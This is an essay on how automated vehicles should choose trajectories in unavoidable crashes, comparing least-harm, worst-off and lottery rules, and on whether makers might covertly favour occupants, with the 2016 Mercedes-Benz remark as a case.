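# How automated vehicles should choose in unavoidable crashes, and whether they could secretly favour their occupants

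## Why automated vehicles face crash choices

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task without a human driver, within stated conditions such as a mapped part of a city. Driverless taxis already use such systems on public streets. Sooner or later, a vehicle like this will be unable to keep everyone safe, and its last movements before the crash will affect who gets hurt. Legal scholars were the first to ask how it should move, and papers in philosophy journals followed from 2014 (Nyholm, 2018, *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars*). A related worry is that manufacturers might secretly design vehicles to favour the occupants, who are their customers.

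An occupant is a person inside the automated vehicle. An outside road user is anyone else on or near the road, including people in other vehicles. Pedestrians and cyclists are vulnerable road users because no vehicle body protects them. Risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm expected from it. In an unavoidable crash, every trajectory available to the vehicle carries a serious risk of harming someone, though any of them may turn out to be harmless. A crash rule is a principle that ranks those trajectories.

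### From sensing to steering

An ADS's cameras, radar and laser scanners feed a perception stage, which identifies objects such as a parked van, a cyclist or a plastic bag. A prediction stage estimates where each moving object will be over the next few seconds. The motion planner then uses a formula called a cost function to score possible trajectories, each a combination of braking and steering, and selects one. A control stage turns that trajectory into commands to the brakes, steering and motor. The cycle repeats many times a second, even after a collision becomes certain. As Nyholm and Smids (2016) point out in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, the car can still calculate the likely consequences of different ways of crashing.

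Value judgments can enter at any of these stages even if no one writes code about ethics. Patrick Lin, a philosopher who has worked with Ford and Tesla, complains in Stanford CIS's *Morality, ethics of a self-driving car* that some automakers "simply deny that ethics is a real problem". He thinks they make ethical judgments all the time, when they decide which objects the car will detect, what the software will expect those objects to do, and how the car will react.

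### Goodall's argument

Much of the later literature builds on an argument by Noah Goodall, a transportation researcher in Virginia. In *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, Goodall (2014) argued that even a car with perfect sensors and software will sometimes crash. Goodall explained the physics in a companion chapter, *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2014). At 100 km/h, a passenger car takes three seconds to stop and a loaded tractor-trailer takes eight. To be truly safe, a vehicle would have to predict what everyone around it will do for that long, and nobody can do that on a busy road.

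In robotics, an inevitable collision state is a position and speed from which every possible movement ends in a collision. A planner can avoid such states by checking its trajectories, as long as the obstacles are predictable. Human drivers, pedestrians and deer are not, so around them it can only lower the odds of entering one. It also can't take evasive action whenever something looks dangerous. Goodall gives the example of a "flying pass", in which a driver speeds towards a stopped queue and swerves into a turn lane at the last moment. Until the swerve, this looks just like the start of a rear-end collision, and a car that took evasive action every time would itself be a hazard.

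Goodall's simplest case of a crash that no software could prevent is a car waiting at a traffic signal, with queued vehicles on all sides, while a distracted truck driver approaches from behind. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*, an entry in an incident registry, reproduces a report by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, of a similar crash one night in June 2026 in Scottsdale, Arizona. A speeding SUV cut across two lanes and hit the rear of a Waymo car stopped at a red light. The SUV's driver went to hospital with serious injuries. Two months later in Dallas, according to police quoted in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026), another car struck a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, and he died. These cases confirm Goodall's claim that automated vehicles will crash, but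 they do not show that the software had a choice to make.

An automated vehicle cannot always avoid a crash choice by braking or handing control to a human. Lin (2016) argues in *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars* that hard braking is dangerous on a wet road or with a truck close behind. Handing over control takes too long. In some simulator experiments, drivers who had been reading or napping needed up to 40 seconds to regain awareness of the situation, while a typical accident allows one or two seconds. A driverless taxi may have nobody on board who could take over.

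Goodall next argues that some of the movements before a crash have moral content. In an example he adapted from Gary Marcus, an automated car is crossing a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus veers into its lane. The car can swerve left off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash for its own occupants but spares the bus. It can hit the bus head-on, causing a moderate crash for both vehicles. Or it can try to squeeze past on the right. If the bus returns to its own lane, nobody gets hurt, but the bus has drifted so far that this is unlikely, and otherwise the two vehicles collide off-centre, which is worse than the head-on crash. To compare these options, the software needs the probability of each outcome and a number for how bad it is. Goodall thinks the probabilities are technically harder to determine, but that setting the severity numbers is the harder moral problem, because someone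 has to put death, injury and damage on one scale and decide whether the number of people on the bus matters.

A rule that seems merely prudent can also contain a moral choice. Lin returns to the example of the car at an intersection with a truck approaching from behind, and adds children on the crossing in front. The car is programmed to avoid a rear-end collision whenever it can do so safely, so it turns right. Its occupant escapes whiplash, and the truck continues through the space the car left and hits the children. A better planner would predict the truck's path and recognise the danger to the children. But its designers would then have to specify how large a chance of hurting a child is acceptable to spare an occupant whiplash, a judgment the simple rule seemed to make unnecessary.

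### Why a programmed choice differs from a reflex

Human drivers end up in the same situations, and people rarely blame them for the particular way they crash. Lin gives the example of a driver who is startled by an animal, swerves into oncoming traffic and kills a family. The driver is unlikely to be prosecuted for that alone, because a forced, split-second reaction involves no forethought, malice or negligence. Programmers don't have that excuse, because the car acts on what Goodall calls "logic developed and coded months or years ago", by people with time to think and colleagues to consult. Lin even says that a deadly cost function could count as premeditated homicide if its author foresaw the result, and as gross negligence if not. Lin is a philosopher, and this is a severe reading of the law, since the author of a general rule has no particular victim in mind, but programmers do have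 more time to think than drivers.

Nyholm and Smids argue that the car's split-second "decisions" only carry out decisions people made at the planning stage, when they could take into account anything they thought relevant. They consider leaving the matter unprogrammed a choice too, because it gives up control over something people have a duty to control. Nyholm later compared this to sending out the Titanic without lifeboats in the belief that it was unsinkable.

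A vehicle's responses can be fixed before a crash even if no engineer wrote them down, because a manufacturer may train a neural network on recordings of human driving. Goodall warned that a system that learns from what people do, instead of what they think is right, could learn to push a neighbouring car into oncoming traffic to save its occupant, as a human driver may do to save himself.

### The trolley and the tunnel

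Writers on the subject nearly always use the trolley problem. Philippa Foot introduced it in 1967 with the driver of a runaway tram, who can only steer from a track where five men are working onto another where there is one. In the most familiar version today, a bystander can pull a switch to divert the trolley from the five to the one, and most people think this is permissible. Most also think it is wrong to push a heavy man off a footbridge to stop the trolley, although the same number of people would die. For Judith Jarvis Thomson, who named the problem, the puzzle was why the two judgments differ. In Lin's automotive version, an inattentive driver is about to run over five pedestrians when the car's safety system takes control and swerves, killing one other person. Anyone who thinks killing is worse than letting die has a reason to object. So does a manufacturer's lawyer, because the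 company may now be responsible for causing one death instead of failing to prevent five.

In these cases the person choosing is not in danger, but in the tunnel problem they are. Jason Millar, who then taught robot ethics at Carleton University, presented it in Robohub's *An ethical dilemma* (2014). You are riding in an automated car on a single-lane mountain road, close to a narrow tunnel, when a child runs out, trips and lies in the lane at the entrance. The car can go straight on and kill the child, or swerve into the wall and kill you. In a poll of the site's readers, reported in Robohub's *My autonomous car, my safety*, 64% would have the car go straight on and 36% would have it swerve. An override switch would not solve the problem, as the philosopher Roger Crisp notes in the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *The Tunnel Problem*, because there may be no time to use it.

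Millar focused less on which choice is right than on who should make it. He argued that this is an end-of-life decision for the occupant, and medicine leaves such decisions to the patient. In his view, a designer who imposes one choice on every buyer acts like a paternalistic doctor. The analogy has a gap, because a patient who refuses chemotherapy risks only her own life, while an occupant who tells the car to go straight on sacrifices the child's.

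On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car with no safety operator on board hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). The child had minor injuries, and NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation. By Waymo's figures, reported in Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026), the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6, while an attentive human driver in Waymo's model would have hit the child at about 14. Nothing in NHTSA's account suggests that the car weighed an occupant's safety against the child's. The regulator is mainly asking whether, before the crash, the car was cautious enough, including in its speed, for being so close to a school at drop-off time.

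### How real crashes differ from the thought experiments

*Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* argues that critics who call such cases unrealistic must also name the difference that stops a conclusion about trolleys from applying to cars. There are at least four candidates.

Nyholm and Smids develop the point about uncertainty most fully. They imagine a truck heading straight for a car with five occupants. The car can save them only by mounting the pavement, where an elderly man is walking. This resembles a trolley case, except that the car can only estimate the truck's weight and speed, and the truck driver may yet brake or steer back. The road may be slippery, the occupants' chances depend on their age and seat belts, and the pedestrian might jump clear. Many people who would refuse to save the five if it were certain to kill him might accept a 1% chance of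 killing him, and thinking about trolley cases gives no practice in such judgments.

Real cars also have far more than two options. The planner can combine braking and swerving in any proportion, and Goodall observes that at highway speed the best option may even be to swerve and accelerate. Most of these options don't involve choosing whom to hit. For example, crossing the centre line to give a cyclist more room moves some risk from the cyclist to the occupants and oncoming drivers, and cars routinely make manoeuvres like this. Goodall later proposed this kind of risk management as an alternative to the trolley framing.

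Foot's tram driver steers once, but a crash rule applies repeatedly, in every vehicle that runs the same software. NHTSA estimated that about 3,067 vehicles had the ADS involved in Santa Monica. In November 2026 it opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over their behaviour around school buses, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). At that scale even a small risk matters, because a rule that imposes a 1% chance of death on a pedestrian can be expected to kill one person in every hundred such encounters. Whoever sets the rule is choosing a policy, and can revise it with a software update.

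Finally, the party that programs the car also profits from it, whereas the bystander at the switch gains nothing either way. Goodall noted that a manufacturer has an incentive to protect its cars' occupants first, because few people would buy a car that might sacrifice their family for a stranger. He had no example of a company that had done this. Lin thinks there may also be an incentive to spare outsiders, because a car that did so might bring its maker fewer lawsuits.

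Millar separated the question of how a car should react from the question of who should decide. The seller's interest raises a third question, whether the car follows the rule its maker declares. The first question is moral. The second is about authority, so someone can be sure that a car should treat everyone alike and still deny that a company's engineers may impose this on buyers, or can accept a legislature's right to choose a rule they think mistaken. The third is a factual question about software, and the evidence for it is in code, tests and crash records. A company could publish an impartial rule, get every regulator to approve it, and still sell a car that protects its occupants by endangering a pedestrian.

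## Rules that compare outcomes

Some crash rules compare only the risks each trajectory puts on each person, regardless of who caused the danger, who has right of way or who owns the car. These rules can still favour different trajectories given the same risks, as an invented example shows.

An automated car with one occupant comes round a bend and finds a pedestrian in its lane, a cyclist on one side and a concrete barrier on the other. It can brake straight ahead (A), swerve towards the cyclist (B) or swerve to the barrier, perhaps clipping the pedestrian on the way (C). To keep the arithmetic simple, only death counts as harm, with a value of 1, so a person's risk is their chance of dying.

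| Trajectory | Occupant | Pedestrian | Cyclist | Total | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: brake straight | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| B: swerve towards the cyclist | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| C: swerve to the barrier | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.18 |

A rule that minimises total risk picks B. A rule that protects whoever is worst off picks C, where the most endangered person has a 0.18 chance of dying. A rule that gives priority to the occupant picks A.

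A rule of staying in lane, which doesn't compare outcomes, also picks A, so someone who saw only the crash could not tell whether the car was following that rule or one that favours its occupant. *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making* (2022) describes both a rule that the car never leaves its intended course and a rule that it takes the path with the least severe injury. It attributes the first to Kant, which is a loose reading. Kantian ethics, as Nyholm describes it, is about choosing rules fit to be universal laws, and such a rule could well require a car to swerve.

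The philosopher Derek Leben makes a similar comparison in *Ethics for Robots* (2019). He imagines a path with a harm score of 10 for the car's occupant and 80 for a cyclist. The path scores 90 if the harms are added, 80 if only the worst-off person counts, and 10 under pure self-interest, which counts only the occupant. He expects all three methods to produce safe driving in normal traffic and to differ only in slight changes of angle and speed, which add up over millions of encounters. He predicts that adding would lead to fewer collisions and the worst-off rule perhaps to fewer fatal ones, and suggests testing this by simulation. The second prediction is doubtful if the scores are chances of death, because choosing the lowest sum would then also minimise expected deaths.

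### Least expected harm

Goodall wrote the least-harm calculation as a formula:

f(X) = Σ s(x) · P(x | X)

X is a trajectory and x is one of its possible outcomes. The software multiplies the severity of each outcome, s(x), by its probability if the car takes that trajectory, P(x | X), and adds up the results. For example, the cyclist's 0.22 under B could come from a 0.55 chance of a collision and a 0.4 chance that the collision kills her. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) describes a planner developed in Munich that divides the total by the number of road users, so that scores do not rise on busy streets. This does not change the order of the trajectories, because the divisor is the same for all of them.

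Goodall proposed a version of this rule as a first step, feasible with 2014 technology. Developers, lawyers, engineers and ethicists would openly agree on a system that minimises overall damage, with a few widely accepted rankings: injury is better than death, property damage is better than injury, and vulnerable users get priority. A safety metric, perhaps based on the value-of-life estimates used in medicine, would decide cases that these rankings don't settle. If the rules conflicted or gave no answer, the car would brake and evade. He warned against measuring harm in money, because a car that minimised insurance costs would hit the cheaper of two vehicles.

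The obvious argument for the rule is that fewer people die. Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller, as Nyholm summarises them, also argue for it from self-interest. Everyone wants the best chance of surviving whatever accident they end up in, and they get it if all cars minimise harm. In the example, someone equally likely to be the occupant, the pedestrian or the cyclist has about an 8% chance of dying under B, 9% under C and 13% under A. Nyholm objects to deriving a moral rule from self-interest. He thinks that after a crash, people will want to know what moral value directly justified the way it happened. He also cites Dietmar Hübner and Lucie White, who object that people are involved in risky traffic to different degrees, and that this should affect their rights. A person who never rides in a car, for instance, will never be the occupant.

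The cyclist has a more direct complaint, because she was in no danger under A and B makes her the most endangered of the three. *Coping with Moral Dilemmas in German Criminal Law Theory and Justice* considers the driver of a full school bus who deliberately runs over a pedestrian on the pavement to avoid a sudden, deadly obstacle. Under German criminal law the driver acts unlawfully, however many children he saves, because he may not avert a danger to some road users by moving it onto another. The law may still excuse him because of the conflict he was in, but a programmer writing the vehicle's rules is not in that conflict.

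A defender of least harm can reply that cars move risk from one person to another all the time, and that the cyclist benefits from the same rule on days when she is the pedestrian. This reply is convincing for small risks that everyone shares, but much less so when the car is almost certain to kill a bystander, because someone who is killed cannot benefit from the rule later.

### Leben's rule for the worst-off

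Leben wanted a rule for cars that does not let many people's gains outweigh one person's loss. In a 2017 paper, he applied one from the political philosopher John Rawls, who asked what terms people would agree to for their society if a "veil of ignorance" hid their own place in it. Rawls argued that they would make the worst position as good as possible, a principle known as maximin.

The philosopher John Danaher works through the method in Philosophical Disquisitions' *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017). The car estimates each person's chance of survival under each action, finds the lowest chance in each, and takes the action whose lowest chance is highest. In Danaher's case, four pedestrians stumble into the road in front of a car with one occupant. If the car brakes, it hits the pedestrians and each has a 0.05 chance of surviving. If it swerves into a wall,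 the occupant has a 0.01 chance. Under either action, everyone else has a 0.99 chance. Because 0.05 is higher than 0.01, the car brakes, although the expected number of deaths is 3.81 for braking and 1.03 for swerving. If the 0.05 and the 0.01 changed places, the car would swerve, and the expected number of deaths would be about one instead of about four.

Leben has since changed how the rule handles ties. He originally deleted every copy of the tied lowest value and compared what was left. That makes the payoffs (1, 2, 2) and (1, 1, 2) equally good, although the first is better for one person and worse for nobody. He now deletes one copy at a time, a procedure known as leximin, and the first option wins. When a trolley will certainly kill either five people or one, the old method leads to a random choice and the new one to saving the five. But the number of people still matters only when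 the harms are exactly equal, which a car's estimates would almost never be.

Other engineers have drawn different rules from Rawls. The Munich planner's maximin principle minimises the greatest possible harm whatever its probability, whereas Leben's scores already include probability. All three trajectories in the invented example could kill someone, so the Munich principle alone would not distinguish between them. *Automated Driving Without Ethics* (2023) argues that when a car cannot avoid a collision, the road users involved should ideally share the expected harm equally. It also requires the car to keep following the traffic code, and suggests a danger threshold based on the probability of severe injury. Trajectory C comes closest to equal shares, with a gap of 0.18 between the most and least endangered people, against 0.21 for B and 0.40 for A. But equality alone would favour a trajectory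 that gave all three people a 0.40 chance of dying. Leben's rule avoids this because it never increases the risk to the worst-off person just to make the risks equal.

The best case for the worst-off rule is that it can be defended to each person separately. If the car takes C, the occupant can object to a 0.18 chance of death, but every alternative gives somebody a higher chance. The cyclist could also object to her risk under B, and under the least-harm rule the only answer to her is that other people gained more than she lost.

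### Keeling's criticism

The philosopher Geoff Keeling rejects Leben's proposal in *Against Leben’s Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017). According to Nyholm's summary, Keeling argues that Leben misreads Rawls and that people behind the veil of ignorance would be irrational to choose Leben's rule.

The complaint about Rawls partly concerns what the people behind the veil are dividing. Rawls had them divide primary goods, which are things anyone would want whatever their other aims. Survival is plausibly one of these, but Keeling doubts that a probability of survival is. The people in Leben's version are therefore choosing between gambles, and they need a reason to treat gambles the way Rawls treated goods.

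The complaint about rationality relies on a standard assumption of decision theory, the Archimedean property. If someone prefers a good outcome to a middling one, and the middling one to a terrible one, then they would accept some small enough chance of the terrible outcome to get the good one instead of the middling one. For example, people who cross a road to pick up a banknote accept a tiny chance of being killed.

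An extreme case, again invented, shows how the worst-off rule conflicts with this. One trajectory gives one person a 20% chance of dying and leaves 99 others safe. Another gives all 100 people a 19% chance. The worst-off rule picks the second, with 19 expected deaths instead of 0.2. Someone behind the veil, equally likely to be any of the 100, would then face a 19% chance of death instead of 0.2%. Even with a million people, when the chance of being the one at risk would be tiny, the rule would still pick the trajectory that endangers everyone.

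Danaher reports two replies that Leben gave to the milder case of the four pedestrians. One was that people who really did not know who they would be might favour maximin, and the other was that every moral rule gives some counterintuitive results if people follow it consistently. The first reply fails for the 100 people, since a self-interested person who knows the figures has an obvious reason to prefer the 0.2% chance. The second is true but would excuse almost any rule. Leben's 2019 book gives a better reply, though it is not addressed to Keeling. He rejects the idea that people behind the veil should maximise their expected value, because this lets the happiness of many outweigh the suffering of one. This claim about fairness may be correct, but relying on it means giving up the attempt to derive maximin from self-interest alone. Keeling seems right that the derivation fails. Fairness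 might still be a reason for a car to protect the worst-off person, but the case of the 100 people suggests that it should not do so regardless of the harm to others.

### The helmeted motorcyclist

Suppose a car must hit one of two motorcyclists, and only one wears a helmet. The helmeted rider is more likely to survive, so a car that minimises harm hits that rider. Goodall raised this objection to minimising harm in 2014 and added that such a car would also choose to hit the vehicle with the higher safety rating. Fortune (2016) reported an example from Lin in which a car must swerve into either a sport-utility vehicle that could probably take the impact or a sedan that might not. Lin said that either choice "leads to problems".

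Leben accepts that the objection applies to his own rule too. The helmeted rider is more likely to survive being hit, so hitting that rider raises the lowest chance of survival. Leben discusses a version of the objection by Jesse Kirkpatrick, a motorcyclist who wrote in Slate that he might stop wearing a helmet if cars would aim at him because he wore one. Kirkpatrick cited government figures that helmets reduce deaths by 22 to 42%.

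Riders probably wouldn't stop wearing helmets to avoid being targeted by automated cars. Leben points out that a rider is far more likely to have an ordinary crash, in which a helmet helps, than to be one of two possible targets for an automated car. Going without a helmet to avoid being targeted would be like refusing to wear a seat belt because belts occasionally injure people.

The unfairness is harder to dismiss. Leben replies that "target" and "punish" are the wrong words, because the program is designed only to raise the lowest chance of survival. He adds that if leximin is what people would choose behind the veil, its results are fair by definition. But the helmeted rider can object without accusing anyone of bad intentions. She wore a helmet to protect herself, and because she did, the rule has the car hit her instead of a rider without one. The appeal to a definition also assumes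 what Keeling disputes. Designers could remove the penalty by programming the car to estimate harm as if every rider wore a helmet, but some unhelmeted riders would then die in crashes that a helmeted rider would have survived.

Few respondents to a poll of Robohub's readers wanted the car to choose between the riders based on who wore a helmet. Only 2% would hit the helmeted rider and 10% the unhelmeted one, while 45% wanted the car just to brake and 3% wanted a random number to decide. Robohub combined the last two groups and reported that 48% favoured chance. But a car that brakes in a straight line hits whoever is in front of it, which doesn't give both riders an equal chance of being hit.

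### Lotteries

A real lottery gives equal chances. In 1977 the philosopher John Taurek argued that someone who can save either five people or one other person should toss a coin, so that each of the six has a 50% chance. Jens Timmermann later proposed drawing one of the six names at random and saving that person, along with anyone who can be saved at the same time. Each name is equally likely to be drawn, but the five have a five in six chance of surviving.

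Scharding (2020), in *Recognize Everyone's Interests*, gives a reason for wanting something like this in a car, arguing that killing a smaller group to spare a larger one on the basis of numbers alone disrespects the humanity of the people in the smaller group. The algorithm Scharding defends would probably kill fewer people, but not only because they are fewer. In Timmermann's draw, the larger group also usually wins, but no one in the smaller group loses simply for being outnumbered.

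Lotteries sometimes select a trajectory known to be worse. If the car in the three-option example picked A, B or C with equal probability, the average total risk would be 0.31, compared with 0.25 for always taking B. Across a fleet, that difference would result in a predictable number of additional deaths.

A defender can answer by leaving out the bad options. Suppose the car drops A and tosses a coin between B and C. Before the toss, the occupant's chance of dying is 0.095, the pedestrian's is 0.06 and the cyclist's is 0.11. The total is 0.265, only slightly above the minimum, and the highest individual risk is 0.11, well below the 0.18 of trajectory C. Before the toss, the worst-off person therefore faces less risk than under any single trajectory. Once the coin has landed, somebody still has a 0.18 or 0.22 chance of dying. Leben uses a lottery only when two trajectories distribute the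 same payoffs among different people, such as (8, 6, 3) and (3, 8, 6). When the totals are more unequal, an equal chance adds more danger and is harder to justify to a victim's family.

### Age and other personal traits

All these rules treat people as interchangeable, but designers could also take personal traits into account. A trait could serve as evidence of how likely someone is to die, or as a reason to count that person's death as more or less bad, and these two uses can have opposite effects.

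Evidence about survival is easy to find. Goodall cites Leonard Evans's analysis of US fatal-crash records. When two similar cars collide, a woman is 28% more likely to die than a man of about the same age, a 70-year-old is three times as likely to die as a 20-year-old, and a drunk driver is twice as likely to die as a sober one. A car with facial recognition could estimate these traits, though Goodall suspects that many people would find this disturbing. Suppose the cyclist in the example is elderly, which doubles her risk under B to 0.44. The total for B rises to 0.47, so the least-harm rule now selects C, and her age protects her. But if the designers also count her death as half as bad because she has fewer years to live, her contribution to the total falls back to 0.22 and the car swerves towards her again.

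Leben would let the car consider physical facts such as size and age, using average values where it cannot measure them. He excludes social facts such as race, religion, gender and occupation. He calls the Moral Machine misguided and dangerous because this online survey asked people to choose between victims such as a homeless person and an executive. The line between physical and social facts is less clear than he suggests, since Evans's figures show that sex affects the chance of dying in a crash.

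He is more hesitant about weighting people by their remaining years of healthy life, as health services sometimes do when they ration treatment. He thinks people behind the veil could justify it, but says it is "skating on thin ice" because it comes close to ranking people by social value. Danaher adds the practical problem that people might have to carry devices that broadcast their health data to passing cars.

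Life-years also fit badly with the worst-off rule, as a case built from Leben's own figures shows. Suppose the car must hit either a person with 30 healthy years left, who would have a 0.5 chance of surviving, or one with five years left, who would have a 0.8 chance, and that whoever it misses survives. If the rule compares only chances of survival, the car hits the older person, because 0.8 is better than 0.5. If those chances are multiplied by the years left, hitting the younger person leaves the two with 15 and 5 expected years, while hitting the older leaves them with 30 and 4. The worst-off person does better with 5 years than with 4, so the car now hits the younger person, which is the opposite of what supporters of life-years want. To protect the young, the rule would have to compare the years each person stands to lose, 15 for the younger and 1 for the older, which is a different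 principle and needs its own defence.

A rule can still count people without ranking them. It can give every death the same weight and prefer one death to five, and the score it gives an outcome will not change if two people with the same risk swap places. Taurek would object even to preferring one death to five, but someone who accepts that preference is not committed to saying that a young person's life is worth more than an old person's. People have equal standing, which rules out such a ranking and is also a reason to count each person once. German law forbids automated vehicles to weigh people by personal traits.

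Occupant priority also changes the weights, but based on where someone is sitting rather than their age or sex. In the three-option example, the least-harm rule would switch from B to A only if the car counted the occupant's risk more than 16 times as heavily as anyone else's. A car with an occupant weight of 10 would still swerve towards the cyclist, as an impartial car would.

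## Whether the car owes its occupants more

An occupant weight above 1 means accepting a larger risk to someone outside the car to spare the occupant a smaller one. A manufacturer that told buyers, regulators and pedestrians about this preference would deceive nobody, but it would still need to justify the preference. In October 2016 a manager at Mercedes-Benz seemed to offer a justification.

### The Mercedes-Benz remark

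In *Save the driver, says Benz*, the journalist Michael Taylor (2016) reports an interview at the Paris motor show with Christoph von Hugo, who managed driver assistance systems and active safety at Mercedes. Von Hugo said that if you are sure you can save one person, you should save that one. "Save the one in the car," he added. He argued that you could sacrifice the car to save people outside, but in a complicated crash nobody knows what happens to them afterwards. "So you save the ones you know you can save," he said. Taylor concluded that Mercedes would program its Level 4 cars, which drive themselves within stated conditions, to protect their occupants.

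Taylor's report appeared on an Australian site on 5 October, and the American magazine Car and Driver published the remark two days later. A national radio story carried by NHPR (2016) repeated Taylor's observation that carmakers had avoided the subject until then. Jalopnik's *Mercedes Decides Who An Autonomous Car Should Save* explained that they had avoided it because a company that chose between its buyers and pedestrians would be telling either the buyers or everyone else that the car might kill them. The Drive's *Autonomous Cars Don't Have a Trolley Problem Problem* said von Hugo had taken a position "inadvertently".

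The company's parent, Daimler, soon told the press that von Hugo had been misquoted and that some of his words were missing. In a statement that Jalopnik's *Now Mercedes Says Its Driverless Cars Won't Run Over Pedestrians* printed in full, Daimler said that neither programmers nor automated systems may weigh the value of human lives, and that it had never decided in favour of occupants. It added that German law does not permit choosing one person over another, and that it would follow the law and whatever society found acceptable. Motor Authority's *Mercedes denies claims its self-driving cars will prioritize own occupants* also reports that the company wanted a broad public discussion of the question.

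The claim of a misquotation is hard to assess. Daimler's statement did not supply the missing words, and Car and Driver told Jalopnik that nobody had notified it of a mistake. The reason Taylor quotes was plainly meant to defend putting occupants first. Auto Express' *Mercedes autonomous cars will protect occupants before pedestrians* has almost the same wording, but this is weak confirmation because it may come from the same interview. The correction did not reach everyone. On 21 October, *Self-driving Mercedes will be programmed to sacrifice pedestrians to save its passenger(s)* (2016), a blog post by the Utrecht research group Responsible Intelligent Systems, still warned buyers that they would be making a moral choice.

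Whatever von Hugo said, he was talking about future cars. His remark is evidence of how one manager thought about the problem, but not of how the software in any Mercedes works.

### Saving whoever can surely be saved

Morris (2016), in *Mercedes-Benz's Self-Driving Cars Would Choose Passenger Lives Over Bystanders*, found von Hugo's reason more persuasive than the commercial one. Its premise is true, since a car has much better information about its own speed, its crash structure and whether the seat belts are fastened than about what a truck driver or a frightened pedestrian will do next. But the reason supports saving whoever the car can save most surely, and that person may be outside the car.

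Berkey's *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* describes a case called Cliffside Road. A bus with a human driver and 30 passengers swerves around an animal into an automated car's lane. If the car stays in its lane, the bus driver will almost certainly swerve back, with a 90% chance of going over the cliff and killing all 31 people. If the car steers into the cliff wall instead, its only occupant has a 10% chance of dying, and the bus is about 99% likely to carry on safely.

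Suppose the occupant would be perfectly safe if the car stayed in its lane. Staying would then raise the occupant's chance of survival from 90% to 100%, while steering into the wall would raise the chance for everyone on the bus from about 10% to at least 99%. Saving the bus is the surest rescue, so von Hugo's reason favours the wall. The occupant would very probably live either way, so staying in the lane is not the surer rescue merely because 100% is higher than 99%.

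Favouring the occupant because the outcome for others is uncertain could also count the same uncertainty twice. If a swerve has only a 60% chance of saving a cyclist, a planner that minimises expected harm already takes that 60% into account. Adding weight to the occupant's side because the cyclist's fate is uncertain would discount the benefit to the cyclist a second time.

### What a maker owes its customer

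A more common argument is that the manufacturer works for the people who buy and ride in its cars. The legal writer Nick Belay holds that cars "must act in the interest of their passengers over anything else", and he considers self-preservation ethically neutral and socially accepted. *Self-driving Cars in Dilemmatic Situations* (Coca-Vila, 2017) quotes Belay in order to disagree with him.

Existing practice gives some support to the view that a car owes its occupants more. Carmakers already design for the people inside, charge extra for better safety equipment, and sell large SUVs that protect their occupants while making crashes worse for people in smaller cars. Few people think this is wrong. It is fair to ask why a firm that may sell a heavier car may not also sell one whose cost function gives more weight to its occupants' safety.

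Berkey, a philosopher who opposes occupant priority, answers that SUVs are morally troubling too. He thinks people miss this because making a product safer for its user usually doesn't make anyone else worse off, and because a single firm that stopped selling SUVs would only lose its customers to another. His position is consistent, but accepting it means giving up a view most readers hold. A less demanding answer is that a seat belt protects its wearer without moving the danger to anyone else, while an occupant weight of 10 has an effect only when it does move danger to someone else.

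A duty to a client also has limits in other professions. A surgeon owes more to the patient on the operating table than to a stranger but, as the criminal law scholar Coca-Vila points out, may not take a kidney from someone in the waiting room to save that patient. Coca-Vila adds that a rule of serving one's own passenger cannot settle a conflict when everyone involved appeals to it.

Favouring the occupants may not serve them either. Stanford HAI's *HAI Weekly Seminar with Todd Karhu* (2019) announced a talk, based on joint work with Tomi Francis, about the possibility that every passenger would be safer if nobody could use an occupant-favouring car than if everybody did. In an invented example, two automated cars are about to collide, and each can steer in a way that lowers its own occupant's chance of dying by one percentage point and raises the other's by three. If both do so, each occupant's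 chance of dying rises by two points. Customers in that position have a selfish reason to want such cars banned. The argument doesn't extend to pedestrians, who have no car that could favour them, and it doesn't address the claim that occupant-protecting cars would sell sooner and so save more lives.

### What a human driver may do

Most people would not condemn a driver for failing to sacrifice his own life to save a stranger, so it can seem odd to demand more of a car. In *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, the philosopher Kauppinen considers the case of Sherry, a careful driver whose well-maintained car goes out of control. She can let it hit Peter, who is sunbathing in a park, or steer into a ravine and probably die. Many moral philosophers believe people may give their own lives some extra weight, and Kauppinen leaves open whether Sherry may do so here.

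Kauppinen denies that Sherry's prerogative to favour herself would pass to a programmer. A neutral person steering her car by remote control would not have their own life at stake and would have no special reason to favour her, and Kauppinen places the programmer of an automated car in the same position. A defender of occupant priority can reply that the programmer is the occupant's agent, more like a bodyguard than a passer-by. But an agent can hardly have more latitude than the person she acts for, and even Sherry's own prerogative would be narrow. Kauppinen thinks she might be allowed not to turn away from Peter, but not to turn towards him to avoid the ravine.

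"Not turning away" also has no clear meaning for a planner that selects every trajectory, including the straight one. Justice Everywhere's *What, if any, harm can a self-driving car do?* argues that some constraint against doing harm must apply to automated cars, but that its exact form is unsettled.

Kauppinen's better argument is about when the person chooses. Sherry would be choosing almost certain death, which may be more than morality requires. Someone who gets into a car with an impartial crash rule accepts only a minute chance of dying this way, which is a much smaller sacrifice.

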